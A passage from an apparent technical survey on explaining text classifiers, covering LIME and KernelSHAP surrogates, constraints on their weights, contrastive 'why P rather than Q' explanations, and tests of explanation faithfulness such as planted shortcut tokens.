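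These properties don't determine what score a partly deleted text should have. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, KernelSHAP is only as correct as the rule that supplies those scores. For a text of 20 words, KernelSHAP gives about 15% of its total proximity weight to variants with only one word left and another 15% to variants with one word missing. LIME gives the one-word variants almost no weight. Shapley values are therefore less local than LIME's weights and rely more on fragments whose scores mean little.

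Requiring the surrogate to match the classifier on both the full text and the text with every word removed can still reveal words that a very local fit misses. For example, a review might score 1 with either "great" or "superb" and 0 with neither. A surrogate fitted only to single-word deletions gives both words a weight of zero, while their Shapley values are 0.5 each. The Shapley values show that the two words together account for the score, but 0.5 is not the effect of deleting "great" alone, which leaves the score at 1.

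Roberts, Elahi and Chandrashekar (2022), in *On the Bias-Variance Characteristics of LIME and SHAP*, require the surrogate to match the classifier on both the full input and the baseline input, but keep LIME's proximity weights. Their program sets the last coefficient to Δ, the difference between the classifier's outputs on those two inputs, minus the sum of the other coefficients. This leaves an ordinary least-squares problem with no intercept to estimate. The method takes no longer than LIME, but its coefficients are generally not Shapley values.

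Roberts and colleagues tested the method on a film recommender, using 5,000 variants of each user's viewing history. They removed the films that each explanation ranked highest and measured how far the recommended film dropped in the recommender's ranking. The constraint helped for users with short histories. They attribute this to the weights varying less between samples, and say that for long histories the added bias outweighs this benefit. Short texts, like short histories, have few features, but they did not test the method on text.

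The constraints need only two classifier runs, but the remaining scores still come from sampling. Covert and Lee reduce the sampling error by pairing each variant with its complement, the text made of exactly the words the variant lacks. In the two-word example, the complement of "not" is "bad", so a single pair gives an exact result.

### Restricting the signs of the weights

A program can also forbid negative weights, for example so that readers can interpret the weights as shares of a total. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) does this for explanations that weight training examples instead of words, requiring weights that are never negative and sum to 1. These constraints prevent irrelevant examples from getting large weights that cancel out. Its program computes the unconstrained solution and then moves to the nearest allowed one. This method is fast, but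 the result is usually not the allowed solution with the best fit.

A better reason to constrain the signs of the surrogate's weights is that the classifier itself can only respond in one direction. If a spam filter adds points for suspicious words and never subtracts any, a negative weight must come from sampling noise or the surrogate's poor fit. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) argues that explanations of such monotonic models should respect the known direction. Neural text classifiers usually offer no such guarantee. For example, "bad" raises a sentiment score after "not" and lowers it elsewhere.

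Someone might require "bad" to have a weight of at most zero because it is a negative word. If the surrogate must also match the full text, the weight of "bad" changes from +0.2 to 0, and the other word's weight rises from +0.5 to +0.6. The explanation looks more sensible, but it no longer shows that deleting "bad" from this text lowers the score. Forbidding all negative weights can remove the explanation entirely. For the class "negative", the unconstrained weights are −0.35 and −0.05, so the constrained fit sets both to zero and leaves only a constant.

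A network may not respond to a feature in the direction its developer expects. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) examined a neural network for credit scoring. The score should have fallen as the number of months since the applicant's most recent account opening grew, but it rose on average, and for 70% of the sampled applicants. A surrogate restricted to the expected sign could not have revealed this problem. It is safer to leave the signs unconstrained and report any that conflict with expectations.

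### Restricting which words can vary

A program can also limit what it deletes instead of limiting the weights. According to its documentation, LIME lets users supply their own rule for splitting a text, so a phrase such as "not bad" can be a single feature. Its weight is then +0.4, and the surrogate exactly matches the two remaining variants, the full phrase and the empty text. Grouping reduces the number of weights and avoids splitting phrases that make sense only as a whole. But the user no longer learns that either word by itself scores lower than the empty text, and somebody has to choose the groups in advance.

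The program can also keep some words in every variant. In the two-word example, "bad" gets a weight of +0.5 if "not" always stays, and "not" gets +0.8 if "bad" always stays. Each weight is correct only when the fixed word is present.

Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025), in *TT-XAI*, apply this idea to hospital discharge notes, which often exceed 6,000 tokens. Their classifier predicts whether a patient with kidney stones will stay in hospital longer than the median. The modified LIME deletes only words from a "focus set", which has two sources:

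- A program called RaKUn supplies up to 512 key phrases. It links successive words of the note in a network and ranks each word by how often it lies on the shortest paths between others.
- A second program, Med7, finds clinical terms, from which the researchers exclude categories such as dosage and frequency.

This version did better than ordinary LIME in a small deletion test. Miok and colleagues say the restriction preserves the note's grammar, which is only partly true, since deleting "infection" from "no sign of infection" still leaves a broken phrase. They acknowledge that keyword extraction can lose subtle context and that Med7 can miss specialist terms.

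The more serious risk is that neither program uses the classifier to select the words. If the classifier relies on a department's name or standard wording outside the focus set, the explanation cannot show that reliance. LIME revealed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting" and "Host" only because it could delete words unrelated to religion. A program could guard against this risk by treating all the words outside the focus set as one additional feature. A large weight on that feature would indicate that something important is missing from the list.

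### What a linear surrogate cannot represent

None of these constraints lets a linear surrogate represent negation. In any linear surrogate with separate weights for the two words, "bad" has the same effect whether "not" is present or absent, so

g("not bad") − g("not") − g("bad") + g(empty text) = 0

The classifier's scores give 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the surrogate's four absolute errors must add up to at least 0.9, and constraints only change which texts the errors fall on.

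| Constraint | Error on "not bad" | Error on "not" | Error on "bad" | Error on empty text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.225 | +0.225 | +0.225 | −0.225 |
| One word only | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Full text fixed | 0 | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Full and empty text fixed | 0 | +0.45 | +0.45 | 0 |
| Full text fixed, "bad" not positive | 0 | +0.50 | +0.20 | −0.20 |

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes how LIME's weights can mislead a user. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad", so a user might expect "not" to have a positive influence in other reviews, such as one that calls a film "not good". The paper proposes using rules, called anchors, instead of weights. In this example, the anchor states that if a sentence contains both "not" and "bad", the classifier will label it positive with a probability of at least 95% when the other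 words vary. The rule makes clear when it applies, but it doesn't show how much each word contributes or what happens when one is missing.

A program can keep numerical weights and still remove all four errors in the two-word example by adding features for pairs of words. The weight of "bad" is then −0.4, its effect when "not" is absent. To find its effect in "not bad", the user has to add the pair's weight of +0.9. Using only neighbouring pairs keeps the number of features small but misses the negation in "not a bad film". If the program allows all pairs, it must again select a few.

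A small decision tree can represent the same interaction without a special feature. It splits first on whether "not" is present and then, on each branch, on whether "bad" is. Its four leaves contain the four scores, which a user can read directly. *LIMEtree* (2020) fits such trees as surrogates and increases their permitted depth or width step by step to balance fidelity against complexity. *FAT Forensics* (2019) illustrates the advantage on points in a plane, where a tree follows a curved class boundary more closely than a straight line does.

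Trees are inefficient when words affect the score independently. If ten such words each change the score by a different amount, a linear surrogate needs ten weights, while an exact tree needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. A tree of depth three can use at most seven words in total, and at most three of them for any one text.

The usual way of growing a tree can also miss an interaction, because it chooses each split by how much that split immediately reduces the error. If a classifier returns 1 when a review contains both "not" and "bad" or neither, and 0 otherwise, splitting on either word alone does not reduce the error, so the tree may start with an irrelevant word. A surrogate that includes the pair as a feature can detect this interaction. For ordinary reviews, in which many words contribute separately and only a few combine, a linear surrogate with a few selected pairs is usually better. A tree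 suits short texts in which two or three words together determine the label.

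## Reading the weights as "why this class rather than that one"

When a classifier has more than two classes, a word can be strong evidence against one rival class and almost no evidence against another, as the exclamation mark is in Jurafsky and Martin's sentiment model. A user of a classifier that sorts news into sport, business and politics may therefore want to know why it labelled an article "sport" rather than "business".

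### Contrastive questions

A contrastive question has the form "why P rather than Q?" In classification, P is the predicted class and Q is the contrast class. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller's survey of the social sciences, reports that most researchers in the area regard all why-questions as contrastive, even when Q is unstated. The answer depends on Q. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since heat is a reason to do either.

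According to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), a good answer to "why P rather than Q?" cites a cause of P together with the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. If a text classifier predicts class P rather than class Q, the answer can therefore include the absence of a word typical of Q, but not a word that supports both classes equally.

If the user doesn't name Q, a program could take it to be "anything other than P". Miller's survey cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's objection that a full answer would then have to list all the causes of P. It also cites two dissenters, Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some why-questions have no implicit contrast.

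Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, tested how much the contrast matters when people explain a text's label. Annotators marked the words in 100 short biographies that showed why the person was, for example, a nurse, or why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. They marked eight words on average without a contrast and four with one. Annotators who answered different versions of the question agreed with each other about as well as those who answered the same version, so the contrast did not lead people to a clearly different kind of evidence.

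### What an ordinary weight contrasts

With two classes, a surrogate's weights are already contrastive. If the probability of "positive" is f, the probability of "negative" is 1 − f. The 1 affects only the surrogate's constant term, so each word has the same weight for both classes but with the opposite sign. In the two-word example, "not" and "bad" have weights of +0.35 and +0.05 for "positive", and −0.35 and −0.05 for "negative". Eberle and colleagues found agreement of 0.99, where 1 is perfect, between contrastive and ordinary explanations of two-class sentiment classifiers, although they used gradient-based methods instead of surrogates.

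With more than two classes, a surrogate fitted to P's probability contrasts P with all the other classes together. The probabilities sum to 1, so if every class's surrogate uses the same words and variants, a word's weights sum to zero across the classes. *LIMEtree* points out that when P's probability is 0.5 or less, the surrogate's output doesn't show whether another class is more probable than P or several classes share the remaining probability.

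Suppose the word "record" always adds 2.0 to the logit for sport and 1.9 to the logit for business, and subtracts 0.5 from the logit for politics. Sports articles mention record times and business articles mention record profits, so the word supports both classes. The table shows the effect of deleting the word from two articles.

| Text | Sport | Business | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 50% | 49% | 1% |
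| Article A without "record" | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| Article B | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| Article B without "record" | 8% | 0.2% | 92% |

The deletion has the same effect on the logits in both articles, but it lowers the probability of sport by 7 percentage points in article A and by 42 in article B. The drops differ because sport's main rival in article A is business, whose logit falls almost as much as sport's, while in article B it is politics, whose logit rises.

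For gradients, it is possible to calculate exactly how much each rival counts. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, re-examined a method for image classifiers by Wang and Wang. The explanation of P's probability is proportional to

(explanation of P's logit) − Σ αₛ · (explanation of class s's logit)

where the sum runs over the other classes, and αₛ is the probability of class s divided by the total probability of all classes except P. By this formula, business makes up 98% of the comparison in article A and politics makes up 98% in article B. A surrogate fitted to probabilities very close to the text gives much the same mixture. Its user sees one weight for "record" and is not told which rival it mostly refers to.

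### Fitting the odds of two classes

To compare P with Q alone, the program can fit the surrogate to their log-odds:

log(p_P / p_Q) = z_P − z_Q

Here p_P and p_Q are the two probabilities and z_P and z_Q the logits, so the other classes drop out. The program then minimises

Σ π(z) · [log(p_P(z) / p_Q(z)) − g(z′)]²

with the same variants, masks and proximity weights as before. Because least-squares explanations are linear, it can also fit one surrogate to each logit and subtract the weights. If a web service returns only probabilities, their logarithms work just as well, since they differ from the logits by an amount that is the same for every class.

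| Question about "record" | Calculation | Weight | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why sport rather than business? | 2.0 − 1.9 | +0.1 | multiplied by 1.1 |
| Why sport rather than politics? | 2.0 − (−0.5) | +2.5 | multiplied by 12 |
| Why business rather than politics? | 1.9 − (−0.5) | +2.4 | multiplied by 11 |

"Record" explains little of why the classifier ranked sport above business, but much of why it ranked sport above politics. These weights are the same in articles A and B, and they are consistent with one another, since 0.1 + 2.4 = 2.5.

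We can't answer any of these questions from the logit weight of +2.0 alone. A classifier that added 5 to all three logits whenever "record" appeared would return the same probabilities, but its logit weights would be +7.0, +6.9 and +4.5. Only the differences between the weights affect the prediction. Eriksson and colleagues saw a similar effect in nine image networks when they made tiny changes to the pixels. Changes guided by the gradient of a class's logit raised that logit, while changes guided by the contrastive formula raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy.

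Subtracting one surrogate fitted to probabilities from another can give a word a nonzero weight even when the word doesn't affect the relative odds of the two classes. Suppose that deleting a word changes the probabilities of P, Q and a third class from 60%, 30% and 10% to 20%, 10% and 70%. P is twice as probable as Q both before and after, so the word has no effect on their log-odds. But the difference between their probabilities falls from 0.3 to 0.1, so the word would appear to favour P over Q by 0.2, although it only makes the third class less probable relative to both.

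### Why separate word lists cannot be subtracted

The subtraction works only if both surrogates use the same words. Programs that limit the number of words, for instance with K-Lasso, usually select them separately for each class. If "record" is selected for sport but narrowly excluded for business, a user who counts the missing weight as zero gets +2.0 for sport over business instead of +0.1. The final refit can add another error by inflating the weights of the remaining words.

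The program can avoid both errors by fitting the log-odds first and selecting words for that surrogate. "Record" would then probably be left off the list for sport rather than business and appear near the top for sport rather than politics. The program could also fit both logits on every word that appears in either list, and then subtract.

*LIMEtree* solves the problem with a single decision tree for several classes. The classes share the same splits, and each leaf stores an estimated probability for every class, so a user can compare any two classes by following one path. The fit minimises the squared error summed over the classes. In the paper's example, an image classifier assigns 99.28% to "tennis ball", 0.67% to "golden retriever" and 0.04% to "Labrador retriever". The golden retriever is about 17 times as probable as the Labrador, but both probabilities are so small that this difference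 hardly affects the squared error. The tree can learn much about the breeds only from variants of the image that hide the ball and make a dog the likely answer.

### Log-odds near 0 and 1

Log-odds make such small probabilities visible, but they can also exaggerate them. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds of a two-class classifier, and a rise from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. In the two-word example, with all four texts weighted equally, raising the classifier's score for "not bad" from 0.9 to 0.999 would double the weight of "bad" from +0.05 to +0.10 in a surrogate fitted to probabilities. In a surrogate fitted to log-odds, the weight would rise from +0.20 to +2.56.

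Log-odds magnify small differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. This is useful when a classifier is nearly certain and the user wants to know what evidence lies behind its certainty, but harmful when those differences mean little. A probability that the computer rounds to zero has no logarithm, so the program must substitute a small number. If class P has a probability close to 1, substituting 10⁻⁶ for the probability of class Q gives log-odds of about 14, and 10⁻¹² gives about 28. A single variant of the text with such an extreme value can dominate the fit.

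With three or more classes, P and Q can also both be improbable. Suppose a fragment gets 99.99% for politics, 0.009% for sport and 0.001% for business. Its log-odds for sport against business are 2.2, the same as for a text that the classifier rates 90% sport and 10% business. Multiplying each proximity weight by p_P + p_Q would reduce the influence of such fragments, but it would also make the neighbourhood depend on the chosen pair.

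### CLIMAX

Nanavati and Prasad (2023), in *CLIMAX*, propose replacing LIME's linear regression with logistic regression, which models the log-odds as a sum of word weights. Their method has two versions. L-CLIMAX fits the log-odds by weighted least squares:

minimise Σ π(z) · [log(f(z) / (1 − f(z))) − φ·z′]²

Here φ is the list of weights and z′ is again the mask. CE-CLIMAX uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers:

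minimise −Σ [f(z) · log σ(φ·z′) + (1 − f(z)) · log(1 − σ(φ·z′))]

where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) turns log-odds back into a probability. Nanavati and Prasad print this formula without the minus sign, but minimising it in that form would reward the worst fit. CE-CLIMAX leaves out the proximity weights.

L-CLIMAX gives much more weight than CE-CLIMAX to errors on variants where the classifier is nearly certain. Suppose a surrogate predicts 0.99 for a variant that scores 0.999, and 0.5 for one that scores 0.6. L-CLIMAX's squared error is about 32 times as large for the first variant as for the second, while CE-CLIMAX's avoidable cross-entropy loss is only a third as large. CE-CLIMAX can also handle scores of exactly 0 or 1, so it is the safer choice when a classifier is often nearly certain.

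Both versions try to balance the classes in the neighbourhood, as follows.

1. The program adds Gaussian noise to the input's features and widens the noise until the neighbourhood includes every class.
2. It adds more variants of the rarer classes. It either duplicates existing ones or draws new ones from a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the variants as several overlapping clouds of points.
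3. It may then thin out the neighbourhood with influence functions, which estimate how much the surrogate would change if one variant counted slightly more. Variants with more influence on the fit can be kept in preference to redundant ones.

Balancing helps when nearly all the variants have the same label, because the surrogate then has little information about the other class. But widening the noise makes the explanation less local, and duplicating a variant has the same effect as raising its proximity weight. For text, a point from a Gaussian mixture may not correspond to any mask or sentence. Thinning doesn't save any classifier runs on the original variants, because the program needs their scores to estimate each variant's influence.

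The published results on text are two worked examples, a Quora question and a newsgroup post about religion. CLIMAX and LIME agreed on many words, but CLIMAX's scores differed more from one another. Nanavati and Prasad take the larger differences as a sign of better contrast, but the change from probabilities to log-odds would produce them anyway, because a small change in probability corresponds to a change at least four times as large in the log-odds. Their numerical tests used random forests on four two-class tabular datasets of medical and radar data. In those tests, CLIMAX's top five features varied less between runs than those of LIME, BayLIME or S-LIME, but this doesn't show how stable CLIMAX is on text.

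### Can a regression surrogate contrast classes?

Nanavati and Prasad argue that LIME cannot be contrastive because a single linear regression can't use the probabilities of both classes. This is incorrect when there are two classes, since each probability determines the other. Their formula for LIME omits the constant, which makes the claim look true. The table shows unpenalised fits to all four texts of the two-word example.

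| Word and type of fit | Weight for "positive" | Weight for "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", no constant | +0.53 | +0.13 |
| "bad", no constant | +0.23 | +0.43 |
| "not", with a constant | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| "bad", with a constant | +0.05 | −0.05 |

Without a constant, both words appear to support both classes because the weights also have to account for the overall level of the scores. LIME's software includes a constant, which makes the weights for one class the exact negatives of those for the other.

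CLIMAX's formulas also omit the constant. Its weights still correctly change sign when the classes are swapped, because the log-odds do. But without a constant, the surrogate assigns a mask of zeros a probability of 50%, whatever score the classifier gives the empty text.

With more than two classes, CLIMAX contrasts one class with all the others combined, as LIME does, so its logistic regression doesn't separate "why not business?" from "why not politics?". In the "record" example, deleting the word lowers the log-odds of sport against all the other classes combined by 0.28 in article A and by 2.48 in article B. A linear regression on the log-odds of the chosen pair does separate the two questions, as would a softmax surrogate that jointly fits separate weights for all the classes.

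### Evidence from words that are not in the text

Sometimes the best explanation for why an article was classified as sport rather than business is that it never mentions shares or profits. A surrogate fitted to deletions cannot reveal this, because deletion adds no words. XPROAX's decoded variants do contain new words. It calls words that occur in the text intrinsic and words that occur only in the variants extrinsic. If an extrinsic word has a negative weight for P, its absence favours P.

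Cai and colleagues connect an extrinsic word to the original text by editing the text to include the word where it fits best. In one example, a classifier labels "would not recommend" negative. Replacing "not" with the extrinsic word "definitely" gives "would definitely recommend", which the classifier labels positive. Because the edit also removes "not", it doesn't show that "definitely" caused the change. The classifier's score for "would recommend" would separate the two effects.

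In another example, a random forest labelled "fries are n't worth coming back" positive, and LIME and XPROAX both identified "worth" as the main reason. XPROAX also gave the extrinsic word "not" a strong negative weight. This suggests that the forest labelled the review positive rather than negative because it had not learned to use the fragment "n't", although it had learned to use "not".

Cai and colleagues worked with two classes, so their landmarks, the real texts from which the search starts, always came from the other class. With more classes, a program could restrict the landmarks to texts that the classifier assigns to Q. Otherwise, the extrinsic words for an article about sport might come mostly from articles about politics, even if the user had asked about business.

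### Projecting the hidden vector

With access to the classifier's last hidden layer, a program can isolate the contrast between two classes geometrically. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, subtract the output weights of Q from those of P:

u = w_P − w_Q

If the last-layer vector is h, the difference between the two logits is u·h, leaving aside any constants in the output layer. Movement at right angles to u changes both logits equally. The program therefore replaces h with its projection onto u:

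C(h) = [(u·h) / (u·u)] · u

Suppose w_P is (2, 1), w_Q is (0, 1) and h is (3, 5). The logits are 11 and 5. The direction u is (2, 0), so the projection of h onto u is (3, 0), which gives logits of 6 and 0. The second coordinate of h added 5 to both logits, so removing it leaves the difference at 6.

To measure a word's contrastive effect, Jacovi and colleagues replace it with a mask token and calculate

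δ = p_P / (p_P + p_Q) − q_P / (q_P + q_Q)

where p and q are the probabilities before and after the change. The ratio p_P / (p_P + p_Q) is P's relative probability, meaning its share when only P and Q count. It depends only on their log-odds, which the projection leaves unchanged. Anyone who can obtain the two probabilities can therefore calculate δ for a word without access to the hidden layer.

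They first planted artificial tokens in the training data to mark particular classes. The method correctly identified the tokens and the classes they distinguished. They then examined a classifier that assigns biographies to 27 professions. The table shows the average drop in P's relative probability when they masked names and pronouns.

| Predicted profession | Contrast class | Fall in relative probability |
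|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | attorney | 10.5 points |
| Paralegal | accountant | 1.2 points |
| Paralegal | composer | 0.02 points |
| Nurse | physician | 3.5 points |
| Interior designer | architect | 4.1 points |

In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys are men. The classifier apparently uses names and pronouns to tell these otherwise similar professions apart. An explanation of "paralegal" against everything else could easily hide this.

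The tiny figure for composers is harder to interpret. When P is already far more probable than Q, the relative probability is close to 1 and can hardly change. A fall of 1 in the log-odds lowers it by 23 points if the log-odds start at 1, but by only 0.06 points if they start at 8. Masking the names might therefore affect the log-odds against "composer" as much as those against "attorney". Reporting the change in log-odds next to δ would show whether it does.

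### Searching for a contrasting text

A program can also search for a counterfactual edit that makes the classifier choose Q. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), Yin and Neubig distinguish this task from explaining why the model chose P instead of Q. A successful edit is evidence about that choice, but it doesn't measure how much each word contributed to it.

*GRACE* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) presents a search method for explaining neural networks that classify tables of numbers. The method uses the network's scores and gradients to estimate which class has the nearest boundary with P, then moves the input towards that boundary by changing as few features as possible. It also avoids choosing features that carry much the same information. With at most five features changed, about 80% of its attempts reached the intended class on average. In one example, roughly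 halving the frequencies of "credit" and "money" turned a message from spam to legitimate. The method changes the frequencies in a table, so someone would still have to write a message that matches them.

CAT, from Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2021), in *Let the CAT out of the bag*, edits the text itself. It ranks the words by their importance to the classifier, masks important ones or inserts masks beside them, and has BERT fill the gaps. It then keeps the candidates with the highest total of five terms:

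- the largest change in any attribute, meaning a topic such as medicine or politics that a separate classifier detects
- a penalty for each attribute that changes noticeably
- the highest score of any class other than P in the edited text, minus P's score in the original
- a reward for fluency
- a penalty for the number of edited words

If one edit is not enough, the program repeats the process on the best candidates. In one example, replacing "Discovered" with "influenza" in the headline "New Human Species Discovered" changed the label from science and technology to world news. CAT also reported that the topic of medicine had appeared.

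CAT changed the label of all 500 test texts in each of four datasets. On news headlines, the number of words it edited was 19% of the original word count, compared with 42% for MICE, an earlier method. Some of this advantage may come from an easier task, because CAT moves towards whichever other class is easiest to reach, while MICE targets a class the user chooses. GRACE also selects the class automatically. To answer a question about a particular class Q, CAT would need to use Q's score in the third term instead of the highest score among the other classes.

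The edited headline also doesn't show whether the label changed because "Discovered" was removed or because "influenza" was added. Running the classifier on "New Human Species" would help to tell which. A surrogate for the log-odds of the two classes could suggest which words to edit, and the search could then test whether the edits produce Q.

### Checking a contrastive weight

To check a contrastive weight, the program should delete the word and measure the change in the log-odds of P against Q. A fall in P's probability is not enough, because the lost probability may have gone to a third class. For "record", the weight of +2.5 against politics implies that the odds of sport against politics will fall by a factor of about 12, and the weight of +0.1 against business implies that the odds of sport against business will hardly change. The program should then repeat the measurement for the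 other classes. If the odds of P fall equally against all of them, the word is general evidence for P and doesn't specifically explain the choice between P and Q.

Jacovi and colleagues found such a difference in a classifier that predicts whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They removed information about word overlap from the hidden vector. When the classifier had predicted "follows", this lowered the probability of that answer by 0.433 relative to "neither" but by only 0.006 relative to "contradicts". Word overlap therefore helped the classifier to rule out "neither" but had little effect on whether it ruled out "contradicts".

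Eriksson and colleagues ran a similar check on an image classifier for bird species, using images whose second most probable species had a probability above 10%. They kept only the regions that an explanation marked as evidence for or against one of the two most probable species, blurred everything else, and measured how probable that species was relative to the other. The results below are for GradCAM, a gradient method that highlights image regions.

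| Regions kept | Intact image | Explanation of the logit | Explanation of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the most probable species | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Against the most probable species | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| For the second species | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Against the second species | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The logit explanation failed in the last row, where keeping only the supposed evidence against the second species made that species more probable relative to its rival. The probability explanation got the direction right every time, probably because these two species held most of the probability, so the explanation was mainly a comparison between them.

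A surrogate's weight averages a word's effect over many contexts, so a test on text should use several variants that differ only in that word. The test should not replace "record" with a word such as "profit", which would itself be evidence for business.

Even a correct contrastive explanation may add little to an ordinary one. Eberle and colleagues compared the two for classifiers of five medical professions and of eight classes of animals, and found that they hardly differed. For the medical professions, both also agreed about equally well with the words people had marked. A contrastive surrogate is most useful when a word strongly supports both P and Q, as "record" does, or when the user suspects that a particular distinction rests on the wrong evidence.

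## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Deleting a word and measuring the change in the classifier's output checks only the weight the surrogate gives that word. To score whole explanations and compare explanation methods, researchers measure how closely the surrogate's output matches the classifier's, explain classifiers whose important words they already know, delete the words an explanation ranks highest, or compare the top-ranked words with those people mark as important. These tests are all indirect, and each can give a misleading explanation a high score.

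### Local fidelity

The cheapest test needs only the neighbourhood. R² compares the surrogate's errors with the variation in the classifier's scores:

R² = 1 − Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² / Σ π(z) · [f(z) − f̄]²

Here f̄ is the weighted average of the scores. R² is 1 if the surrogate reproduces every score and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. A simpler measure is label agreement, the share of variants that the surrogate and the classifier label the same way.

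Label agreement can be high even for a surrogate that contains no information. If a classifier labels 95% of a text's variants negative, a surrogate that always predicts "negative" agrees with it 95% of the time. R² is low for this surrogate, but it can also be low for an accurate one. When the classifier's scores hardly vary, errors of 0.01 can bring R² down to 0, even though they are too small to matter in practice.

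R² also depends on the neighbourhood. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if two particular words are both present and 0 otherwise. If each variant keeps each word with probability 0.5, the best linear surrogate has an R² of 0.67. If that probability is 0.9, R² rises to 0.95. The classifier is the same, but only 1% of the variants now lack both words, instead of 25%, so the surrogate can fit the others more closely. A method that stays closer to the original text can therefore have a higher R² than LIME without describing the classifier any better. A fairer comparison would test both surrogates on the same texts, using texts that neither was fitted to.

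A surrogate with a high R² may also describe behaviour that never occurs in practice. Rychener and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a classifier that mislabels only texts without a verb. If it labels every fragment of "The food was nice" as positive except those without "was", a surrogate with a single weight on "was" reproduces its labels perfectly. R² is then 1, but the explanation is useless for ordinary sentences. More generally, a classifier may behave differently on artificial variants than on real texts, so an explanation fitted to the variants can mislead an auditor.

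Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of the surrogate's fidelity and using it to choose between kinds of surrogate, such as linear models and trees. This is a sensible first check. If the estimate is low, the weights do not describe even the variants, and the user should discard them. An explanation with a high estimate can still be unfaithful in other ways.

### Classifiers whose important words are known

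A stronger test explains a classifier whose important words the researchers already know. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. They restricted both kinds of classifier to at most ten words for any one review. They then explained the predictions on 400 test reviews from each dataset with lists of up to ten words, and calculated

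recall = (used words that appear in the explanation) / (all words the classifier used)

LIME, with 15,000 variants per review, recovered more than 90% of the words on average for both classifiers and both datasets. A greedy method that removes one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because a single removal often doesn't change a tree's prediction.

We can infer little about transformers from this result. A logistic regression on word features is linear in the log-odds, so LIME's linear surrogate already has almost the right form. Both classifiers also ignore word order, so they treat a text with missing words like any other text. BERT uses word order and combines the words in every layer, and its output can depend on all of them. The test was also lenient, because the explanations were long enough to include every word the classifier could have used, and recall doesn't depend on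 the order or signs of the weights.

Nobody can list the words that BERT uses, but researchers can train it to depend on words they have planted, as Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021).

1. They invented tokens that did not occur in the dataset and added them to the classifier's vocabulary.
2. They inserted the tokens into copies of existing texts and labelled these copies by a fixed rule, whatever the text expressed. This made the dataset 20% larger.
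3. They trained one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. They tested both on texts that all contained planted tokens. The first BERT classifier labelled at least 99.7% of them correctly and the second only 50%, so the first must have been using the tokens.
5. They explained the first classifier's predictions and calculated the precision, which is the share of the top k words that were planted, where k is the number of planted tokens in the rule.

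They used three rules. In the simplest, a single token determined the label. In the second, the token counted only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. The table shows each method's range of precision over three datasets for BERT, using one of the method's better settings.

| Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
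| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |

LIME almost always found the planted token when there was only one, but often missed one when there were two. This is probably partly because a linear surrogate has to assign joint effects to individual words. With the default bandwidth, two words that matter only together each get a weight of about 63% of their joint effect, so other words can more easily outrank them.

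An explanation method can work very well on one kind of network and poorly on another. The gradient norm did best on BERT, but on an LSTM, a recurrent network, its precision for the two-token rules was only about 0.5, compared with 0.66 to 0.85 for LIME.

Bastings and colleagues also compared LIME's ways of removing words. Replacing words with the "unknown word" token worked better than using BERT's mask token in almost all settings, and deleting them was worse on average than either. The researchers suggest that the classifier handles the unknown-word token better because that token, unlike the mask token, appears during training on labelled examples. Increasing the number of variants from 100 to 1,000 raised the precision for one token in online comments from 0.67 to 0.98, but a further increase to 3,000 helped little.

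### Weaker shortcuts and mixed texts

The planted tokens are unrealistic because they have no other meaning and always decide the label. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names in film reviews instead. They trained the language model GPT-2 to classify reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. Although the names occurred in just 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the researchers replaced the original actor's name with the "negative" actor's name.

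They then put either the "negative" name or a random one into 1,000 positive reviews and measured how well each explanation method's scores separated the two kinds of name. Integrated Gradients did worse than both LIME and a new method that uses the network's attention heads, the components that move information between words. The new method left a wider gap between the scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. It also runs the network only once, whereas LIME ran it on 3,000 variants. The test ignored the signs of the scores, so a method could pass even if it linked the name to the wrong class.

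Another test avoids retraining the classifier. Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, joined sentences from different classes into one text, which they call a mosaic. When a method explains the class "positive", its positive weights should fall on the positive sentences and its negative weights on the others. The score is

(weight in the right place) / (total weight)

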